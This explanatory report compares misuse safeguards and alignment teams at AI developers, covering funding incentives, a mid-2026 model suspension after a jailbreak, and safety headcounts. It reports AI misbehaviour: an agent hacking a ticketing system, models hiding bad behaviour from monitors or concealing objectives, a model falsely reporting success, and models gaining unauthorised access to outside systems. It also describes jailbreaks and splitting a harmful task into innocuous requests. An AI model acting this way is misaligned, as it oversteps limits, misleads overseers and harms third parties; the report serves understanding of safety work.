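# Misuse safeguards teams and the funding of safety work at AI developers

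## What misuse safeguards teams do and how they differ from alignment teams

Companies that develop large AI models employ staff to stop customers from using those models to do harm. Anthropic calls these staff its Safeguards team, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind divide the work among several teams. The same companies employ alignment researchers, who study whether the models themselves do what people intend. Both kinds of work are called AI safety, but a company has a clearer commercial reason to pay for safeguards, because a customer who builds malware with a product puts sales of that product at risk.

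### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse means a person using an AI model to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack or a fraud. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, gives the example of a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims or acting in ways that its developers and users did not intend. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that are already occupied, which the user did not want it to do.

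Shah and colleagues sort risks by who has the bad intent, because the defence depends on it. To stop malicious users, developers try to keep dangerous abilities out of their reach. DeepMind first tests whether a model has such an ability. If it does, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, limits who gets access, and guards the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run). The defence against a misaligned model starts with training. Developers have to judge whether the model's answers are good, which gets harder as the model becomes more capable than its overseers, and then train it to behave well even in situations nobody checked. In case that fails, they treat the model as an untrusted insider, an idea from computer security, and monitor and restrict what it does.

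Misuse safeguards teams and alignment teams also face different problems in testing. A developer can test its misuse defences by asking a red team to play the attacker and try to break them. DeepMind's plan gives the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the red team. In tests for misalignment, the model itself may learn to evade detection. Shah and colleagues are therefore wary of training a model on its monitor's verdicts, since the model might learn to conceal bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

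Misuse and alignment work overlap. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, which involves both misalignment and misuse. Progress on one problem also does not automatically help with the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. A model that does what its user wants is also more useful to a criminal. Their argument is strongest if alignment means obeying the user. If it means following the developer's intent, then refusing to help a criminal is part of being aligned, and training a model to refuse belongs to both fields.

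### The people who do each kind of work

A safeguards team builds and runs a developer's defences against misuse: detection, blocking, account enforcement and usage policy. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering among its members. Much of this work predates AI developers. Social media companies and online marketplaces have long employed "trust and safety" staff to enforce rules on users, and Anthropic still lists some vacancies under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", including *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026). Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, previously built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to RSA Conference's speaker biography *Jacob Klein*.

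Other members of the team come from machine learning. Anthropic advertised its *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025), a job building misuse detectors, under "AI Research & Engineering". It listed its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job running experiments on how to understand and steer powerful models, under the same department. So a safeguards team hires from two labour markets, and alignment teams compete with it mainly for people from machine learning.

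Alignment researchers try to make models do what people intend and to find out whether they do. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that works out how to train models to understand what users are asking for, act faithfully on it within safety constraints, verify what they did and report their limitations honestly. The team publishes papers and also puts promising techniques into the models OpenAI deploys. Alignment problems can occur even when the customer means no harm, as when a model skips half a task and reports success.

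### One request through the defences

Suppose a customer asks Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files by encrypting them until the victim pays. Ransomware is one of the prohibited uses that Anthropic intends Fable 5's automated filters to block entirely.

Some safeguards are in place before a customer enters a prompt. Policy specialists on the Safeguards team write the Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude. Outside experts on subjects such as terrorism and child safety help them test the policy against difficult prompts.

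The model itself may then refuse. Researchers on Anthropic's fine-tuning teams, which adjust a model's behaviour after its main training, teach it to decline such requests. Safeguards staff discuss with them which behaviours to train in. Anthropic says that when testing turns up harmful answers, the two groups can change the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Refusals sometimes fail because users find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

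A safety classifier is a smaller, separate automated system that checks requests or answers and flags or blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5, whether or not the model would refuse it. When a classifier flags a request, the system may block it or pass it to a less capable model, which can answer without giving an attacker as much help. Machine-learning engineers build the classifiers and generate artificial examples to train them on. Other engineers keep them efficient enough to read trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models process.

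A patient attacker might split a harmful task into requests that could each pass as ordinary programming, such as an encryption routine on Monday and a way to copy files between machines on Thursday. Anthropic uses software that summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries together, looking for misuse that shows only across an account. Threat analysts then compare the account's activity with normal patterns, check it against outside reports of attacks, and follow hacker forums. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its investigators also try to identify who is behind the activity, where the evidence allows.

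Enforcement analysts then review flagged accounts, apply the Usage Policy to decide what happens to the customer, and escalate unclear or severe cases. Anthropic asks that analysts who work on cyberattacks have experience in fields such as malware analysis or exploit development, and in reviewing content or investigating abuse at volume. The penalty can be a warning, a suspension or a ban. Anthropic banned millions of accounts in the first half of 2026, and it lets banned users appeal.

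The case can also lead to changes in the defences. An analyst who finds a gap in the rules reports it to the policy designers, and reports a missed or mistaken detection to the engineers and data scientists. Findings from outside the company also lead to changes. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained an improved classifier to block the technique, accepting that it would also flag more harmless coding requests. Safeguards can also be adjusted to flag fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier with expert advice and retrained it on new data produced from those rules, so that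 fewer people with ordinary health questions would trigger it.

Throughout this process, safeguards teams look for misuse by customers. Alignment researchers run similar monitors where no customer is involved. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* describes systems that monitor for misbehaviour during the company's largest training runs. The team behind them studies how far overseers can rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

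### How three developers divide the work

Anthropic runs its misuse defences through one large organisation, Safeguards. A 2025 hiring post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, describes its focus as "present day and near future harms". These include everyday abuse and, once a model can provide it, help with the most dangerous weapons.

In 2025, after releasing its Constitutional Classifiers (safety classifiers trained from a written set of rules), Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team of ten named people under Mrinank Sharma. The team would study resistance to jailbreaks, automated red teaming and monitoring "both for model misuse and misalignment". Anthropic published the announcement on its Alignment Science blog and said the team would work closely with the much larger Safeguards organisation, which builds the deployment infrastructure, implements safety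 mechanisms and maintains user policies. The researchers expected this arrangement to show them quickly whether their methods worked, give them practice in putting safety techniques into a live product, and help them spot early warning signs of misalignment. The announcement describes only the team's plans, so it does not show how the team later split its time.

Anthropic has since set up another research group, Safeguards Labs. *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, an April 2026 job listing, describes a new team that tests safety methods through offline analysis and on a portion of live traffic. Its members decide when an idea is ready for a production team and when to abandon it. Anthropic planned for roughly three researchers to every software engineer. The listed research topics are mostly about misuse, such as finding malicious organisations and accounts, but the listing also allows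 for "other safety needs".

Anthropic's Alignment team is separate from its safeguards team. It trains and tests Claude's character and honesty, works on oversight, and investigates incidents. Anthropic also lists two other separate groups, Interpretability, which studies how models work internally, and the Frontier Red Team, which tests what they are capable of. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, the company published an alignment assessment of four such cases. Safeguards analysts also look for unauthorised access, but they look for it in customers' accounts, whereas this assessment examined the models' own conduct.

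OpenAI divides this work differently. According to OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety*, its Safety Systems group is responsible for evaluations, safeguards, red teaming and deployment decisions, and works on them with the Integrity and User Operations teams. An Intelligence and Investigations team detects and disrupts abuse and gives other teams evidence for policies and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Technical Abuse Investigator*. OpenAI also has an Alignment group, but some alignment research takes place in Safety Systems. One team there studies the risks of future misaligned systems, and another trains AI agents to avoid severe unintended outcomes. OpenAI advertised roles on these teams in *Researcher, Misalignment Research* and *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, respectively.

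Members of OpenAI's Alignment group also build oversight systems that the company uses internally and in its products, including a monitor for the actions of its coding agent Codex, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) presents protection against misuse and against misalignment as one task once a model is on the market. The company's reporting lines also combine the two. In August 2026, a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The statement appears in an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an article whose central claim OpenAI disputes.

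Google DeepMind plans for misuse and misalignment in a single technical strategy, and has an AGI Safety & Alignment team for research. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people at most mental tasks.) The company handles misuse through its Frontier Safety Framework, under which it tests models for dangerous capabilities and adds security and deployment measures where it finds them. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at DeepMind that approves models for release, while other expert reviews and forums handle applications built on them. Above these, an AGI Futures Council brings together senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In April 2025, Dragan and colleagues described two internal councils: an AGI Safety Council under DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, which recommends safety measures, and a Responsibility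 and Safety Council, which checks projects against the company's AI principles.

At all three companies, some people work on both problems, and a team's name doesn't reliably indicate how much of its effort goes to each.

### Two claims about money and people

One claim is that safeguards work pays for alignment research. A company that has to stop jailbreaks in order to sell its model will pay for classifiers, monitoring systems and staff who understand how models fail. Alignment researchers can then use much of this at little extra cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that the same detection methods apply to misuse and misalignment, including probes, which are low-compute detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. In its strict form, the claim is that there is a cross-subsidy, in which safeguards work covers part of the cost of alignment research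 that does not earn back what the company spends on it.

The rival claim is that safeguards work takes people from alignment research. People who can build misuse classifiers can often run alignment experiments too, and Anthropic counts experience with interpretability or probes in favour of applicants for its safeguards engineering jobs. Safeguards work faces launch deadlines and customer complaints, while studies of whether models deceive their overseers can usually be postponed. If skilled researchers are scarce or the safety budget is fixed, growth in safeguards work reduces alignment research, which economists call crowding out.

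Both claims could be true of the same company. Sales that safeguards protect might pay for a larger alignment budget, while several of the people best able to spend it well are building classifiers instead.

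## Why AI developers pay for misuse safeguards

A developer that fails to stop misuse can lose customers, face lawsuits, break the law or lose permission to sell a model. These threats come from different people and differ in how much they could cost and how soon. In the clearest example, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after releasing it, because the US government had restricted the model following a report of a jailbreak.

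### Business customers

Anthropic depends on large customers who can leave quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million. The figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales supplied 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and that much of the company's revenue comes without a long-term commitment. Anthropic's own contracts for computing capacity can run for years and can oblige it to pay for unused capacity, so if customers lost confidence in Claude, income would fall well before costs did.

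Some customers need misuse safeguards for their own products. A shop that builds a customer-service chatbot on Claude does not want a chatbot carrying its name to help visitors commit fraud. A company that uses Claude only to write its own software has a weaker interest in safeguards, because if a stranger uses Claude to write ransomware, the victim will probably be somebody else. It mainly wants the model to follow instructions and stay available, and it benefits from safeguards against strangers chiefly because a scandal or a government order could interrupt its service.

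Anthropic also presents its commitment to safety to investors. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a legal form it calls consistent with that commitment. Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The filing is good evidence of how Anthropic wants investors to see it, but weak evidence that customers choose Claude because of its safeguards or would pay more for them.

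The same prospectus also lists safety problems among the risks to the business. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe threats to the business. Anthropic tells investors that people could misuse its models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. It also warns that misaligned models could take harmful actions on their own. Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the number of pages is a poor guide to what worries managers most. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to look more like a normal business.

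Anthropic has already lost one very large customer over its limits on use. The US government wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections.

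Anthropic expects its public positions to cause further trouble of this kind. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, lists the consequences Anthropic describes to investors, including investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. The company says it still expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

Ordinary customers can object to safeguards too. A programmer whose harmless request sets off a classifier may try a competitor's model. Competition is strong enough to affect Anthropic's prices. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. Customers therefore give developers a reason to pay for safeguards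 that stop misuse without blocking harmless requests, even though these cost more than blocking everything that looks suspicious.

### Lawsuits

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has built protections for different age groups and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

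Only some of these allegations concern misuse, such as a user getting the model's help to plan an attack. When a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, the user has not tried to harm anyone, and the problem is how the model behaves. The lawsuits give OpenAI a reason to pay for both safeguards and changes to how it trains its models. A safeguards team can build a classifier that detects conversations about suicide and directs the user to help. Making the model less likely to agree with a delusion requires training, which is closer to alignment work.

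OpenAI could have to pay damages and civil penalties, and a court could order it to change its product. The states' case rests partly on how OpenAI described ChatGPT, so a developer in its position could reduce the risk by improving its safeguards or by promising less. Anthropic has a similar choice because it began selling shares to the public in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and US securities law lets shareholders sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, including statements about safety. Franzen reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded information from Anthropic on subjects including product safety and security. The demand does not establish that the company did anything wrong.

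Anthropic warns investors that an AI catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, can pay. A developer without insurance has more reason to prevent harm, because it would have to pay for the harm itself. But it can't pay more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, it would lose no more from one ten times worse. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It means that the threat of lawsuits encourages spending to prevent frequent, moderate harms more reliably than spending to prevent rare, enormous ones.

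### Laws in Europe, California and New York

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test those models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (those large enough to affect society as a whole), report serious incidents and protect their systems from attack. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed.

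Signatories to the Code's safety chapter must write a framework for managing severe risks and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model they put on the market. They must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down a model. So the Code covers misalignment as well as misuse. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

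California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or evades the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt.

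New York's RAISE Act, as amended in early 2026, closely follows California's law, including in how it covers loss of control. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. Avoiding a fine of that size would hardly justify paying for a safeguards team. The law has more effect by requiring developers to keep the promises in the frameworks they publish, though it leaves them to decide which classifiers to build and how many analysts to hire. A developer that wants to weaken its framework has to publish the change and give its reasons. A safeguards manager can therefore argue that cutting the team would breach the company's published commitments.

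### ASL-3 as a release condition

A release condition is a safeguard that must be in place before a company may sell a model. Anthropic set one for itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which bases the protections a model needs on what it can do. The policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone with a basic technical education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

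Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require ASL-3. Unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. The standard's security measures make the model's weights harder to steal. Its deployment measures for Opus 4 included classifiers that checked conversations for dangerous weapons content in real time, monitoring for jailbreaks, and rewards for outsiders who found ways to bypass the safeguards.

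Under this policy, Anthropic could not release such a model until the safeguards were ready. A classifier that had been one protection among several became necessary to launch the company's best product, so a delay in the safeguards team's work could delay sales. But Anthropic wrote the condition itself and judged whether its safeguards met it. In June 2026, the US government made that judgment instead.

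### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general sale, with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied to a model. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

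The government then learned of the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. On Friday 12 June, it placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government, Amazon and other partners. It found that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a vulnerability in only one case, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had allowed only routine defensive work and had exposed none of the abilities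 that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

This finding comes from the company whose product was off the market, but others can check it because it is specific and several of the models belong to competitors. If it is right, the suspension prevented little harm directly, because an attacker could have used another model. The government still had some reason for caution, because officials had learned of a way past a very capable model's safeguards three days after its release and could not immediately tell how much further the method would go. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act.

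Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

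The new classifier also burdened customers by adding to the number of false alarms. Anthropic had already given Fable 5's classifiers a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch, so they blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Programmers looking for ordinary bugs were now more likely to get an answer from the weaker model, although the technique that prompted the change had, on Anthropic's evidence, given attackers nothing new.

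Anthropic also committed to further spending after the episode. It announced a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a programme through which outside researchers could submit them. It promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government testing and research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first measure. With an agreed scale, a government might be less likely to halt sales over a minor jailbreak.

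Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that government actions like the earlier suspension could happen again, and could damage its reputation with customers, partners and employees regardless of the outcome.

### An illustrative estimate of the lost sales

A rough estimate of lost sales is revenue per day, times the number of days offline, times the share of sales that depended on the missing model. Rijo gives Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as $11,555 million, or about $127 million a day. The model was unavailable for about 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. At that rate, Anthropic's total revenue over 19 days would be about $2.4 billion.

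The share is a guess, so the table shows results for several values. It also includes the same calculation with third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million, or about $184 million a day, because sales were growing fast and daily revenue in late June was probably above the second-quarter average.

| Share of sales that depended on Fable 5 | Lost sales at $127 million a day | Lost sales at $184 million a day |
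|---|---|---|
| 1% | $24 million | $35 million |
| 5% | $121 million | $175 million |
| 10% | $241 million | $350 million |
| 25% | $603 million | $875 million |

The figures in the lower rows are probably too high. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's other Claude models stayed on sale throughout, so most customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. Subscribers may also have kept paying during a short interruption. Lost profit is also smaller than lost revenue, since serving fewer requests can free computing capacity for other uses.

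For comparison, suppose a safeguards team has 200 people who each cost $1 million a year, including pay, shares and overheads, for a total of $200 million before the cost of running classifiers. The headcount and the cost per person are assumptions, chosen to be easy to adjust. The total would be about 3% of Anthropic's annual spending on staff, based on doubling the $3.15 billion Franzen gives for the first half of 2026. A 19-day suspension would cost as much as the team does in a year if about 8% of sales depended on the model at second-quarter revenue, or about 6% at third-quarter revenue.

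Preventing one short suspension might therefore not save enough to pay for a whole team, and a team cannot prevent every suspension. Anthropic's suspension happened even though the company had strengthened its team before the launch. The commercial case is much stronger if a model cannot be sold at all without safeguards. At the second quarter's rate of revenue, a model responsible for 5% of sales would bring in about $2.3 billion a year, more than ten times the assumed cost of the team. The actual share would be larger, because customers move to the newest model over time.

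Anthropic's published results do not show the actual loss. Its revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, which included most of the suspension, and by about 47% in the third, when Fable 5 was back on sale. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to stronger competition, users' dislike of several Claude models, problems with Fable's retention of customer data and, possibly, seasonal effects. The suspension may have contributed, but a loss of one or two hundred million dollars would be hard to detect in quarterly sales of $11.6 billion.

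### Which of these reasons would also pay for alignment research

A developer can lose sales when its model does harm that nobody asked for, just as it can when someone jailbreaks the model. Anthropic wants customers to give Claude assignments that last for weeks, and eventually to run millions of copies at once. It tells investors that human reviewers may not be able to keep up with such systems, and that the law does not yet settle when an AI agent's actions bind the company using it. Customers have a direct interest in whether the agent does what it is told, because they suffer the damage if it deletes a database or breaks into another company's system. They may therefore care more about alignment work that prevents such failures than about safeguards that stop strangers from using the model to make ransomware.

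Anthropic also uses its own models heavily. They write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. According to Nolan, Anthropic has warned that misaligned model behaviour inside the company could undermine that work and introduce weaknesses into its systems or the training of future models. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to check its models even before any customer uses them.

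Legal duties and release conditions also apply to alignment, but they mostly require tests, monitoring and reports. A developer can satisfy California's law on loss of control by publishing how it assesses the risk and then following what it published, without discovering a better method. Anthropic's policy could require more. In November 2026, the company told investors that it might soon meet the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which, as Rijo explains, would trigger extra safety rules. If those rules required evidence that a model was trustworthy before it could launch, the researchers who could supply that evidence would become as necessary to sales as the builders of classifiers did under ASL-3.

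Slower research has weaker commercial support. For example, no launch date depends on a study of how to tell whether a model is hiding its aims from its testers, and competitors can use any published results for free. Anthropic acknowledges that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline. But a fault that nobody can detect does not yet drive customers away. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve AI, which gives managers a reason to assign researchers to that instead. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is allowed to fund research that never earns back its cost, but its duty to balance profit against the public interest does not specify how much to spend.

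## How many people work on safeguards and on alignment

No major AI developer appears to publish how many people work on its safeguards and how many on alignment. Outsiders' estimates cover different groups of staff. For OpenAI, for example, one estimate is about 200 people in safety roles of any kind, and another is 15 technical safety researchers. Job advertisements, published papers and banned accounts offer only indirect evidence.

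EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), citing the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Coverage of the filing gives total headcount and total staff costs, but no breakdown by team. According to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), Anthropic said in July that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety. The company did not say which jobs that includes.

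### Olson's count of safety staff

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) compared the number of people in safety roles with the size of the companies, and called the result "a rough estimate". According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety, or 3.4%.

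According to Mentat, Olson doesn't define a safety role or explain how she counted. Her total could include the analysts who ban fraudsters, the people who test models for dangerous abilities, policy staff and alignment researchers, or only some of these. Individual companies also differ widely from the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three.

If the 373 includes those two figures, about 170 people remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Anthropic's "hundreds" alone would exceed that. Some of the difference could be new hires, because Anthropic was growing very fast and made its statement four months after the column. Anthropic may also count people whom Olson left out, such as enforcement analysts.

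### A count of technical researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on an online forum, lists organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimates the full-time staff at each. Its estimates are 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI, or 85 in all. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an "intuitive guess". The author aimed to include teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledges that this could miss many employees who work on safety for part of their time.

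Several readers thought the numbers were too low. One put DeepMind's team at more than 40, and another was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were so small. A third noticed that the post gave higher estimates for past years than the author's 2022 version, with the 2016 estimate rising from fewer than 50 researchers across the whole field to more than 100. This reader reasoned that if the author keeps finding people who were missed in earlier counts, the current total is probably 50% to 100% too low.

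The author's reply weakens that argument somewhat. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, whereas the new version assumes that each has always been its present size. That change would raise the figures for earlier years even if the author had found nobody new. But the reader's correction is a reasonable upper range to try, since the objections about individual companies also imply higher numbers.

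The 85 people also include some who are not alignment researchers, since the post's broadest category of technical safety work covers research on jailbreaks, which is mainly about misuse. A separate list of non-technical staff has ten governance people each at OpenAI and DeepMind and no entry for Anthropic. In a discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* on another forum, the author said that the share of staff working on AI safety at the non-technical organisations was also a guess.

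### How the definition changes the answer

The table compares both counts with the same 11,000 employees. The field analysis leaves out xAI, but adding two or three people would hardly change the result.

| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of 11,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers, as estimated in 2025 | 85 | 0.8% |
| The same estimate, raised by 50% to 100% | 128–170 | 1.2%–1.5% |
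| Everyone Olson counted in March 2026 | 373 | 3.4% |

Dividing 85 by 373 suggests that technical researchers make up 23% of safety staff. With the higher estimates, the share is between 34% and 46%. Some of the remaining staff may work on policy or general testing rather than misuse, and Olson may not have counted all 85 researchers. The estimates also come from different years, so if the research team grew between them, its share would be larger than calculated here.

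The same calculation gives odd results for individual companies. At OpenAI, 15 technical researchers out of 200 safety staff would be 7.5%. At Anthropic and DeepMind together, 70 out of about 170 would be 41%. The real gap could be that wide, but the way staff were counted probably explains much of it. For instance, an outsider could easily miss the alignment researchers who work inside OpenAI's Safety Systems group.

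The ratio is therefore only weak evidence that technical researchers are a minority of safety staff. Even doubling the 2025 estimate of their number leaves it below half of Olson's total, but the companies have not released the figures needed to show that misuse teams are, say, three times as large as alignment teams.

### Growth and temporary transfers at Anthropic

Old counts go out of date quickly at a company growing this fast. Olson (2026) reported in early February 2026 that Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees, so the workforce grew to more than two and a half times that size in under eight months. Forty technical safety researchers would have been 2% of the February workforce. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether their number then grew in step with the company, but if it did, there were about 106 by the end of September.

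The company's own figure of "hundreds" covers a similarly wide range. Two hundred people would be about 4% of the September workforce, and 900 would be 17%. The cost estimate above assumes a safeguards team of 200, which is consistent with that range, but so is a team half or twice as large.

Anthropic also moves people between teams for months at a time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in early April. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers switched from training new models to helping with safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before its members could return to their usual jobs, and most had done so by early summer.

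Those 150 engineers equal two-fifths of Olson's total for four companies. Whether to count them as safety staff is debatable, because protecting a company's computers from intruders is different from stopping customers from misusing a model. Someone counting from LinkedIn in May would probably have missed the transfers, since few people change their job title for a temporary assignment. An internal list of staff assignments could have shown many more people working on safety in May than in August.

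### Job advertisements

Job advertisements are public, so they are easier to count than staff. In July 2026, Axios found 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse of its models. They included analyst jobs covering chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime, with pay in the middle to upper $200,000s. Anthropic said it names the exact harm in each job title because it needs candidates with that expertise.

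That practice can also raise the number of advertisements, because a company that advertises separately for a nuclear specialist and an explosives specialist will list more openings than one that advertises for several general analysts in a single post. Axios's count still shows that Anthropic was expanding its misuse work in July, but it includes no comparable number for alignment.

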